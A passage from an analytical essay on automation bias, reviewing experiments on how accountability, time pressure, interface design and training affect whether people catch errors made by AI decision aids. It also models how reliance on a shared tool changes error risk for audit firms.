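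The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students working without an aid missed 0.18. On six other events the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though they estimated its reliability at only about 82%, when it was 94%. Despite these mistakes, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

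People can know that a system makes mistakes and still not look at the gauge beside it, but accountability might give them a reason to look. In the 2000 experiment, the researchers told students that they would be held accountable for different aspects of their performance. Students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both omission and commission errors fell, according to *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), a master's thesis that reviews this work.

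The experiment supports the regulators, but that support depends on what people are held accountable for, which the regulators rarely specify. A junior auditor who has to clear 300 contracts by Friday is accountable to his manager for speed. The experiment gives no reason to think that this kind of accountability would make him open more contracts.

The students could also find the right answer easily, by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong. The junior has to find a refund clause in a long document and understand how it affects revenue, which takes time and knowledge as well as motivation.

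Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found a similar benefit with a much worse aid. They gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task and an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Mistakes could mean firing on their own side or failing to identify an enemy. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. Users get constant reminders to check an aid that is wrong two times in five, but very few to check an audit tool that is wrong once in a hundred contracts, so it would be unsafe to assume that accountability has the same effect with the audit tool.

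### Pilots who felt accountable

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making some professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, though professionals might be expected to respond more strongly to accountability than students. The study put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated airline-style flights in which they could miss problems the automation had not announced, or follow the automation when it was wrong.

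Afterwards the researchers compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

The study can't show that employers should cultivate a feeling of accountability instead of imposing a duty. The researchers assigned the imposed accountability but only observed the felt kind, in an analysis done after the experiment. Careful pilots may both check their instruments and say that they feel accountable, without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots also already answer to their employers and regulators, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. The null result therefore doesn't show that formal accountability is useless for professionals.

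That second point matters for audit and finance because the partner and the senior manager are already accountable under existing rules. The useful question is whether more accountability, or a different kind, would change what they do, but the student experiments compared some accountability with none.

Laboratories also differ from offices in that an authority figure was usually in the room in earlier experiments. Wilkins studied this difference by asking 40 people to play a computer game in which they managed resources alongside an automated agent. Half expected an interview about their decisions afterwards, and he told the other half that he was not collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared with the agent and in both players' scores. The title of the published version, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* by León, Chiou and Wilkins, indicates that the people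 who expected an interview shared more.

The game did not test whether people catch a machine's errors, and sharing more with an agent is closer to cooperating with it than to checking it. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because one group expected an interview while the other thought nobody was recording the game. Participants' ratings of how well they could justify their decisions did not differ significantly between the groups. Still, the result suggests that accountability can affect behaviour when no supervisor is nearby.

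### Process, outcome and audience

The most influential explanation of why accountability works on some people and not others comes from a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, which covered experiments on human judgement in general. They concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people think harder and more critically about their own views. People have to know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, and they must not know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and cares about how they reached the decision.

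Each condition rules out an easier option. People who know what their audience wants to hear can just say it. Wilkins recounts a 1983 experiment by Tetlock in which people who expected to justify themselves to someone with a different position either thought about the issue in a more complex way or shifted their views. People who learn only after deciding that they must justify their decision tend to look for arguments for it.

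An audit partner meets several of these conditions. She knows before she signs that the regulator may inspect the file, and its inspectors are well informed. The junior, however, answers to a manager whose views he knows. If the manager thinks the tool is good and the job is late, accepting the tool's classification is the easiest choice to defend. Accountability that improves the partner's judgement can therefore become, further down the firm, pressure on the person who sees the machine's output to agree with it.

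Lerner and Tetlock's last condition distinguishes process accountability, where a person must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where they are judged on whether the decision turned out to be right. The "reasonable steps" standard for UK senior managers is mainly about process, since a manager who made proper arrangements can escape liability for a bad result.

The evidence does not favour process accountability as clearly as the review implies. The students in the cockpit experiment made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy, which is an outcome rather than a process. In two experiments without automation, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) required people to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. This changed neither the accuracy of their judgements nor how they reached them, though people were less confident on those trials.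 In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand randomly assigned participants, people accountable for results became more accurate than people accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. However, the process group shared knowledge more effectively.

Feedback probably explains part of this. A forecaster learns whether the event happened and can change a method that isn't working. In the cockpit, the gauge showed the right answer. An auditor may never learn that he missed a clause, so a firm can hardly hold him accountable for outcomes unless it creates some, for example by planting errors with known answers. Process accountability doesn't require known answers, but it is easier to satisfy with paperwork. If the firm has approved a tool, the auditor can say he followed it, and a weak forum may accept that as an account of his process.

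### When only one option is left

A system's design can weaken a person's sense of responsibility before anyone asks them to account for a decision. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that accountability could erode if computer systems diminish users' sense of moral agency. She was particularly concerned with military systems, where working through a screen can make operators feel morally distant from the effects of their decisions.

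In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and then had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system had greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, people could choose from all six actions, four, two or only one. They could also reject every action, which they did in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last video, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

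People who had only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people who had two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ from each other. People with one action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about the situation, but they did not blame the developer more.

Over the first nine videos of the experiment, the group with one option chose correctly more often than the others, because the simulated AI always left the right action available. Removing options did not help any other group. The restriction therefore improved performance only when it left people with no meaningful decision, and it is unclear why a person should be asked to choose in that case.

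Faas and colleagues varied how much choice people had, not whether they would be held accountable. The study measured how responsible people felt after the last crash, so it did not show that people who feel less responsible check less. But its results fit with those for the pilots, among whom those who felt more accountable checked more. A bank that gives a loan officer a "confirm" button and no practical alternative can name her as accountable, but she may reasonably not feel accountable. The danger is greater when several parties are involved. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes the concern that clinicians may become less vigilant when they share responsibility with developers and hospitals.

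### When following the machine is safer for the reviewer

Accountability may have too little effect, but it can also push people in the wrong direction. A person who expects to be blamed wants to make a decision they can defend, which may not be the one they think is right.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright's study of American bail judges, used a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging for the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, he can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

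The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since a judge might also follow a recommendation because he trusts it or because it is easiest. Protection from blame is not always harmful. When a judge detains someone who would not have committed a crime, nobody sees the mistake, so fear of blame may already make judges too strict. A recommendation to release could correct that by reducing the judge's exposure to criticism, but it will protect him in the same way when it is wrong.

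Clinicians have noticed similar incentives. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports interviews with 20 of them about software for patients with several long-term conditions. Three worried about the legal implications of not following a recommendation, while two thought AI could support the clinician by helping to document the reasons for a treatment. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatric physicians were wary of the legal risk when their assessment differed from the software's, for example if a tool flagged a patient as a suicide risk. But one also thought a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died.

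These small interview studies show what some clinicians fear, but they don't show how clinicians act. The fear has some basis. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes the argument that once a tool becomes part of the standard of care, physicians may face liability for ignoring it. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice.

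A simple calculation shows how greater accountability can increase reliance. Let *p* be the reviewer's own estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. He faces a penalty *F* if he follows a wrong recommendation and *D* if he departs from a right one. He also cares about the people affected, and minds either mistake by the same amount, *C*. He will depart from the recommendation only if

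*p* > (*D* + *C*) / (*D* + *F* + 2*C*)

Suppose *C* is 10. With no penalties, the reviewer departs from the recommendation whenever he thinks it is more likely wrong than right, so his threshold is 50%. If his employer introduces a penalty of 10 for following a wrong recommendation and 40 for departing from a right one, the threshold rises to 71%. If the employer then multiplies both penalties by ten to strengthen accountability, it rises to 79%. A reviewer who is 75% sure that the machine is wrong would overrule it under the smaller penalties but follow it under the larger ones.

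Checking also becomes less worthwhile. If the quick check he has time for could never make him more than 75% sure that the recommendation is wrong, it can't change his decision, so he may as well skip it. If the penalties are reversed, to 40 for following a wrong recommendation and 10 for departing from a correct one, the threshold for departing falls to 29%, and he will overturn many recommendations that he thinks are probably correct.

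The numbers are invented, but employers create this kind of imbalance in ordinary ways. Software may let staff accept a recommendation with one click but require a written explanation for rejecting it. A manager may question staff whenever they depart from a recommendation but never when they follow one, or set them a target for matching the algorithm, as some insurers reportedly have. Employers may do these things without intending to suppress judgement. It is sensible to ask for reasons when someone overrules a well-tested tool, but asking only then causes the problem. The firm could also pick some accepted recommendations at random and ask staff why they accepted them.

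How accountable people use software also depends on their audience's opinion of it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, point out that anticipating a third party's preferences can lead to worse decisions. They distinguish operating decisions from reporting decisions, such as those behind a company's accounts, where managers answer to more outside parties. A manager choosing an estimate for the accounts may therefore consider how an auditor will react to an algorithm's figure, as well as how accurate it is. If she expects the auditor to accept the algorithm's figure but question her own, she has a reason to use the algorithm's even when she knows something about the business that it doesn't take into account.

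### The missing experiment

Telling people in advance that they will be held accountable for accuracy can reduce automation errors, at least among students doing short tasks with reliable evidence at hand. That is a narrower claim than the regulators' premise. The one experiment here that imposed accountability on working professionals found no significant effect. None of the experiments with automated aids followed people long enough to see whether a benefit lasts, as Wilkins also noted. The forecasting tournament ran for ten months, but it involved no automation.

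A further difficulty is that public officials may follow advice selectively instead of deferring to all of it. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat proposed repeating their earlier Dutch experiment on stereotypes, with some participants randomly made accountable before they decided. The conference abstract reports no result. Even a good result would show only which advice people accept in a survey, not how they behave after months on the job.

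A better test would take place inside a firm that already uses a tool. Researchers would randomly assign perhaps a few hundred junior auditors to four groups for six months. The first group would work as usual. The second would be held accountable for how many of the tool's errors they caught and how many of its correct results they wrongly changed. The third would have to explain a random sample of their decisions, including those that agreed with the tool, to a senior auditor whose opinion of the tool they did not know. The fourth would have to justify only the decisions that departed from the tool, which is the arrangement most likely to increase reliance on it.

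The researchers would have to plant errors. Suppose juniors normally catch 30% of the tool's errors. To be reasonably sure of detecting a rise to 45%, the researchers would need about 160 errors in each group, and more in practice, because some juniors are better than others and results from the same person are not independent. If the tool is wrong once in a hundred contracts, collecting 160 natural errors would take about 16,000 contracts per group, and somebody would have to recheck them all to find the errors. Planting errors avoids most of that work, provided a second team removes them before they can affect a real audit.

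Besides the detection rate, the researchers would have to count the correct classifications each junior overturned and record whether they opened the contract before deciding. They should also compare the first month with the sixth, because a junior who checks carefully while the instruction is new may later go back to clicking "accept".

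## Can a reviewer catch the machine's errors?

A junior auditor with plenty of time and good reason to be careful can open every contract and still miss the refund clause that the tool missed. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1990s, first in flight simulators and later in hospitals. Their figures are hard to compare because some experiments measure how often people follow wrong advice, while others measure how often people miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Some record only how often people agree with the machine, whether or not it is right, which reveals little about the detection rate, *d*.

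### Why careful people miss errors

People who see a figure before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated what share of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. It was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

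In a statistical model of the second set of estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44. Suppose 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and an expert first estimates 20% but then sees an AI estimate of 40%. With these weights, her second estimate would be about 29%. She may even feel that she corrected the AI's figure. But direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so her new estimate would wrongly indicate that the sample is suitable. The laboratory may then run a test that gives a false negative, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

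Averaging two estimates is often sensible, and the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it. The weight of 0.44 probably also overstates the AI's influence. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, and a second look at an image could by itself have moved some experts closer to the truth, and so closer to the AI's estimate when it was right.

Attention is a separate problem, because a good tool makes few errors for the reviewer to find. If a junior reviews 60 contracts a day and the tool is wrong on 1% of them, more than half of his days will contain no errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. The tendency to stop looking is reportedly strongest when the machine classes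 a case as normal. This is a problem for the audit because the tool's equivalent of "normal" is "ordinary", and the contract with the missed refund clause is labelled "ordinary".

A reviewer can look at the evidence and still miss the error. He can skip the part that contradicts the machine, read it and discount it, or read it without taking it in. When Mosier and colleagues asked the professional pilots in their study to describe their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A junior may likewise tell the partner that he read the annex, and sincerely believe it, when he did not.

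Time pressure makes people rely on the machine more, though its effect on errors is less clear. In the pathology experiment, the experts assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one equally often in both conditions, 19 times in 280 in each. When they did so, their estimates were on average 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 points without it. Each average comes from only 19 cases, so the difference may be due to chance. A countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure in a hospital or an audit firm, which comes from the backlog of cases.

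Some checks take nearly as much work as doing the task again, as when the junior has to read the whole contract. Even a little extra work can lead reviewers to correct fewer errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI system. Those who had to supply the right value whenever they rejected an annotation corrected fewer than those who only had to mark it as wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 2,784 participants, and adds that people with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors. Some participants may have noticed an error and let it pass to save effort. A firm that looked only at the final output could not distinguish them from people who had noticed nothing, although the two groups need different remedies.

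The last mechanism, loss of skill, takes longer to appear. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses AI that classifies cells in bone marrow samples. Hospitals want it because specialists are scarce and short of time. But a pathologist who hands over the routine samples sees fewer cells of every kind, and may lose the ability to recognise when the AI is wrong. The argument is plausible, but Gitau offers no measurements to support it.

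Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began working with it. Because the study compared results over time, it can't rule out that other changes at the clinics caused the drop. It also measured how well clinicians worked alone, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes, though losing the first skill would probably weaken the second. A junior auditor who starts his career with AI support may be worse off than these clinicians, because he might never learn to do the work without it.

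### How many errors reviewers catch

The classic figures come from a simulated cockpit. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) apparently reported the same experiment that Skitka described to NASA. Expressed as detection rates, its results show that participants caught 59% of the events that the automated aid failed to announce but only 35% of its wrong instructions. One student resisted all six wrong instructions, while nearly a quarter of the group followed all six.

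Medical researchers often count "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a correct judgement to match wrong advice. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7% in their own study, or 38 of 560 assessments.

Dividing the 38 reversals by all 560 assessments understates how often wrong advice misled experts, because the 560 include the assessments in which the AI was right. Suppose the AI put five of the 20 images on the wrong side of the 25% threshold. The 28 experts would then have received wrong advice 140 times, and the 38 reversals would be at least 27% of the cases in which an expert who had been right received wrong advice. To calculate its detection rate, a firm has to divide the number of errors its reviewers caught by the number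 the machine made.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that erroneous advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, clinicians who would otherwise be wrong in 20 of 100 cases would be wrong in about 25 if given erroneous advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists often failed to correct wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%. Radiologists may have sensed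 a problem more often than these figures suggest, because anyone who rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong category would also have counted as wrong.

*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. They therefore rejected about three-quarters of the errors, while even the most experienced radiologists rejected fewer than half. The errors in the heart traces may have been easier to see, or the radiologists may have come to trust the machine after it gave them ten correct suggestions. A detection rate from one setting is a poor guide to another, so an audit firm would have to measure its own.

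Language models have not removed the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which doctors who used an advanced language model to help with diagnosis tended to defer to its advice, even when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that these models may mislead people more than older software did, because they write fluently and sound confident, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

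*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people agreed with a machine's recommendations. Forty-eight members of the American public were asked to grant or deny parole to candidates whose later record of offending was known. The simulated AI recommendations were right exactly half the time, so they contained no information. Someone who ignored them would have agreed with them about 50% of the time, but participants agreed 58.9% of the time. This suggests the recommendations had some influence, but it doesn't show how many of the wrong ones people caught.

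Researchers can count errors only if they know the right answer. In Gitau's example, doctors diagnose a blood cancer partly by whether at least 10% of the cells in a marrow sample are of a certain type, and experienced specialists disagree about which cells qualify. A pathologist who overrules the AI on a borderline cell may have caught an error or may only be applying a slightly different standard. Auditors have the same problem with contract terms whose effect on revenue is a matter of judgement. Researchers may be able to measure how often reviewers catch missed refund clauses but have no reliable way to measure how often they catch errors in the hardest classifications.

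### Do person and machine together beat the better of the two?

Most studies of decision support compare people who have a tool with people who don't. A stricter test compares the person and machine together with whichever of them performs better alone. If together they do no better, the firm is paying for a second opinion that doesn't improve the decision.

The students in the cockpit narrowly passed this stricter test. With the aid they scored about 89 out of 100, better than students without it. But the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it without checking the gauges would have scored 88. Students with the aid got between five and six of the 12 events on which it failed right, but got about five of the other 88 wrong. They added almost as many errors as they corrected, although they could have scored 100 by relying on the gauges.

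The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that students without the aid outperformed those who had it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the study as a warning about modern cockpits. The warning is fair for the 12 events that the aid got wrong, but students did better with the aid over all 100 events, according to Skitka's figures for NASA.

The mammogram experiment allows a similar calculation using the delegation view's test, which compares the errors a reviewer corrects with the correct outputs he changes to wrong ones. The table shows the results for the 40 mammograms on which the suggestions alone were right 70% of the time.

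| Radiologists | Right rating when the suggestion was wrong | Wrong rating when the suggestion was right | Right overall, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 46% | 18% | 71% |

Only the very experienced group did better than the suggestions alone, and only by about one percentage point. The other two groups did worse, mainly because they departed from correct suggestions. They followed wrong suggestions too often and correct ones too rarely, so telling them to trust the machine less would not have helped much. The researchers chose the 30% error rate, and a real product's might be very different. These results also compare the radiologists with the suggestions alone, not with their own unaided work.

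An expert working with an AI can improve on one measure and get worse on another. With the AI's help, the pathology experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But when the experts switched sides of the 25% threshold to match the AI, they corrected 29 wrong judgements and changed 38 right ones to wrong. The threshold result should matter more to a hospital that uses the estimate to decide whether to run a test. The experts might have made some of those switches on a second look without any AI, so the figures do not prove that the AI made threshold decisions worse. The average errors compare experts with and without the AI, so they do not show whether the two together did better than the AI alone.

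Participants in the parole experiment were more accurate than the machine. They were right 60.2% of the time alone and 59.4% with its recommendations, which is not a significant difference. The useless advice did them little harm, probably because they followed it only slightly more often than chance.

Daish and colleagues, reviewing past work, report that early experiments found teams of people and AI more accurate than people alone, but that many later ones found the teams less accurate than the AI alone. They think the teams did worse partly because people can't recognise when the AI is wrong. But they also cite a 2018 experiment in which untrained people predicted reoffending more accurately and fairly than an AI system did.

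Better models leave fewer errors for a person to correct, and the remaining ones may be harder to recognise. The measurements above come from a simple cockpit aid, simulated advice and a narrow image-reading system, so they can't establish how well people work with a current language model. A reviewer is most likely to help when she has information the machine lacks. For example, an auditor who has met the client may know that it promises its largest customers refunds in side letters, which no tool will find by reading the contracts.

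### What the remedies achieve, and what they cost

An obvious way to reduce anchoring is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's output. Bengio and colleagues report research showing that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract the habit of fixing on the first suggestion. The pathology experiment tested this approach only partially, because its experts made their unaided estimates two weeks before the aided ones, an interval the researchers chose so that memory would not affect the second round. Experts who were more experienced, or more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Those who were more confident in their aided estimates relied on it more, so a reviewer who feels surer after seeing the output isn't necessarily better informed.

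Reviewing takes longer if the juniors classify each contract before seeing the tool's answer. If reading a contract properly takes 20 minutes and confirming a classification takes five, they would need 667 hours for 2,000 contracts instead of 167, and the tool would save them no time. A firm could require this for the riskiest contracts only. A reviewer could still choose wrongly when his answer differed from the tool's, but he would at least know that the two differed.

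Training reduced one kind of error in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study of two-person crews. Participants who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes followed fewer wrong instructions than the others, but they missed just as many events that the automation had failed to announce. According to the summary of this work in *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, the trained participants were also encouraged to verify the system's output.

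A person can be trained to treat a wrong instruction as a cue to check, but when the automation is silent, she has no cue to look. Training might help the junior question a wrong "fixed fee" label, but it would probably help less with a contract that the tool didn't flag. A firm that paid for the training and then sampled fewer unflagged contracts could miss more errors than before.

In one study, crews of two missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. A firm may therefore not fix a weak review by adding another reviewer who sees the same screen. A second reviewer may be more useful if they work without the tool or have different information, though the study did not test either arrangement.

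Showing the machine's uncertainty could direct a reviewer's attention to the cases that need it. Gitau imagines a model that gives a cell a 52% chance of being the cancer-related type. If the screen displays only the more likely category, the pathologist can't tell this guess from a near certainty. The model could show her the 52%, or leave the cell unclassified and pass it to her. Either helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Gitau notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. A reviewer may then give an error marked as 99% certain even less attention than if no figure were shown.

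When a tool declines to classify some items, it also leaves more work for people. If the audit tool referred 10% of the 2,000 contracts to the juniors, they would have to read 200 in full, which would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes each. The time would be well spent if those contracts contained most of the errors, which the firm would need to test on contracts with known answers.

Explaining an AI's advice may not help reviewers catch its errors. Daish and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that explanations other than the AI's own confidence had no significant effect on trust and could make joint decisions less accurate. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made participants more willing to accept advice but no more accurate. A reviewer may take an explanation as evidence that the answer is right, even though it only describes how the system reached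 the answer.

In their own experiment, Daish and colleagues showed participants a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias beside each recommendation. Agreement with the AI fell from 58.9% to 56.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 53% to 63%, but overall accuracy did not change and the researchers could not say why refusals had improved. Participants also found the system harder to use with the chart, giving it a usability score of 65 out of 100, compared with 73 without it.

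The paper's main claim is that the charts made decisions fairer, but chance could explain much of that result. The researchers measured the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates, whichever group it favoured. The average gap was 27 percentage points when participants worked alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with recommendations and charts. But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and gaps of this kind shrink as the number of decisions grows. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance alone. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions did not matter. The similarity between the observed gaps and those expected by chance suggests that they did, and that the charts may have had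 little effect on fairness.

Making disagreement easier is cheaper than most of these remedies. In *Bias in the Loop*, people corrected fewer errors when they also had to supply the right answer. If the firm's juniors do the same, the firm could let them mark a classification as doubtful with one click and have someone else work out the right one. This would probably bring more errors to light, but it would also produce more false alarms, and the second person's time costs money.

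Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may make reviewers so suspicious that they discount sound output. They think the AI Act may encourage this, because a provider can comply by having its system display a warning that its results may be wrong. The deployer then pays for the needless corrections, and wrongly changing a decision may violate the rights of the person it affects.

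The proposed remedy for skill loss is practice. Gitau wants hospitals to maintain their pathologists' expertise as AI handles more of the samples, and Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which organisations can use to check whether staff depend too heavily on AI. They also point out that people delegate to AI because it is convenient, so any rule that makes them work without it gives up some of the benefit. If the audit firm had its juniors classify one in ten of the 2,000 contracts without the tool, they would get 67 hours of practice in total. It is unclear whether that is enough to keep a junior able to spot an unusual refund clause, and the firm could find out only by testing the same people again a year or two later.

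## Does greater reliance raise exposure to risk?

If a junior auditor slowly loses the skill to spot refund clauses, the audit firm is worse off only if his decline outweighs any improvement in the tool. Whether greater reliance raises risk therefore depends partly on the net change in the average error rate. It also depends on whether errors occur one at a time or all at once, and whether the firm uses a cheaper process to make many more decisions, which the average doesn't show.

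### A better tool can leave more errors

Suppose an audit firm has 10,000 contracts to classify, and auditors working without a tool get 5% of them wrong. If a tool has an error rate of *e* and the reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors, then 10,000 × *e* × (1 − *d*) errors remain after review. This formula leaves out correct classifications that the reviewer wrongly overturns, which can make review harmful when a tool is very accurate.

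| Arrangement | System error rate (*e*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors alone | – | – | 500 |
| Weaker tool, attentive review | 4% | 70% | 120 |
| Weaker tool, careless review | 4% | 20% | 320 |
| Better tool, nominal review | 2% | 10% | 180 |
| Better tool, moderate review | 2% | 40% | 120 |

Whether delegation reduces the firm's errors depends on what the firm would otherwise have done. The better tool with almost no review leaves 180 errors. Supporters of delegation can rightly compare this with the 500 that people alone would make, and critics with the 120 the firm had when it used a worse tool and its reviewers paid attention. If the firm could never afford reviewers who catch 70% of errors, the 120 figure is irrelevant.

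Halving the tool's error rate, *e*, offsets a doubling of the share of errors that the reviewer misses. The attentive reviewer misses 30%, so the better tool lets fewer errors through as long as he misses less than 60%. A reviewer who already misses 80% can't get much worse, so complacency adds the most risk in firms where review used to be good.

If the tool is less accurate than the auditors, the firm depends on review to avoid doing worse than before. A tool that gets 10% of contracts wrong matches unaided auditors only if the reviewer catches half its errors.

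Reviewers tend to catch fewer errors as a tool becomes more reliable, so a firm that buys a better tool can't assume that *d* will stay the same.

An error count also doesn't reflect how much each error costs. The errors that remain after a good tool and a quick review may be in the most unusual contracts, which may also be the largest. If the 180 remaining errors cost, on average, more than about 2.8 times as much as an unaided auditor's errors, total losses would be higher with the better tool than with unaided auditors.

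Risk also depends on the number of decisions. When a tool lets auditors read more contracts, the extra errors are mostly in contracts that nobody would have opened before, so the client is no worse off. But when each decision is an action against somebody, making more decisions can harm more people even if the error rate falls. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 debt notices a year and gets 5% wrong, so it wrongly pursues 50 people. If it then buys software with an error rate of 1% and sends 50,000 notices a year because they are now cheap, it wrongly pursues 500 people.

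### The average and the worst year

Suppose a tool misclassifies 1% of contracts in an ordinary year, but in one year out of 50 a fault makes it misclassify half of them. At 10,000 contracts a year, it makes 4,900 errors over the 49 ordinary years and 5,000 in the bad one. Its long-run error rate is about 2%, the same as if it misclassified 200 contracts every year.

A firm choosing between these two tools would probably not see the difference. A five-year record has a 90% chance of containing no bad year, and the tool with the hidden fault then looks twice as accurate as the steady one.

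The firm should still care which it buys. It can investigate 100 errors, correct the accounts and apologise to a few clients. With 5,000 errors in one year, it may not have enough staff to redo the work, and its insurance may not cover the claims. Other firms may be unable to take on so many clients at short notice. The harm from a common-cause error can therefore grow faster than the number of decisions it affects.

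A small random check, like the lender's weekly sample of loan decisions, would find such a fault quickly. Suppose an auditor picks ten contracts at random each month and classifies them without the tool. If the tool misclassifies half of all contracts, the chance that it got all ten right is about one in a thousand. The firm would probably discover the fault after a month, with roughly 400 errors to correct instead of 5,000.

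A narrower fault is harder to find. If the tool fails on one type of refund clause, and only 100 of the 10,000 contracts contain it, a year of monthly checks has about a 30% chance of including none of them. The checks also can't reveal a mistake in the firm's written method, because the auditor follows the same method.

Common-cause errors also happen without software, whenever a manual is wrong and all the staff follow it. But staff working by hand apply a bad rule more slowly than software does, and some may notice that the result is absurd and question it.

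### Many firms, one model

Suppose 20 firms each use a tool of this kind to classify 10,000 contracts a year. The table compares the results if the firms use separate tools, whose faults are independent, with the results if they all use the same tool.

| | Twenty separate tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors a year, all firms | 3,960 | 3,960 |
| Chance that at least one firm has a bad year | 33% | 2% |
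| Chance that all 20 have a bad year together | Practically zero | 2% |
| Errors across all firms in a typical year with a fault | 6,900 | 100,000 |

When firms share a tool, incidents are rarer but much larger. Each firm's own risk is the same in both columns, so no firm has a reason of its own to pay for a different tool. A senior manager could take every reasonable step to control her firm's risk and still contribute to the failure of all 20. This is a gap in any system that judges named individuals one firm at a time.

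The advantage of a shared tool is that the first firm to notice a fault can warn the others. If all 20 firms stopped using it after a month, they would have about 8,300 errors between them instead of 100,000. But somebody has to pass the warning on. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500.

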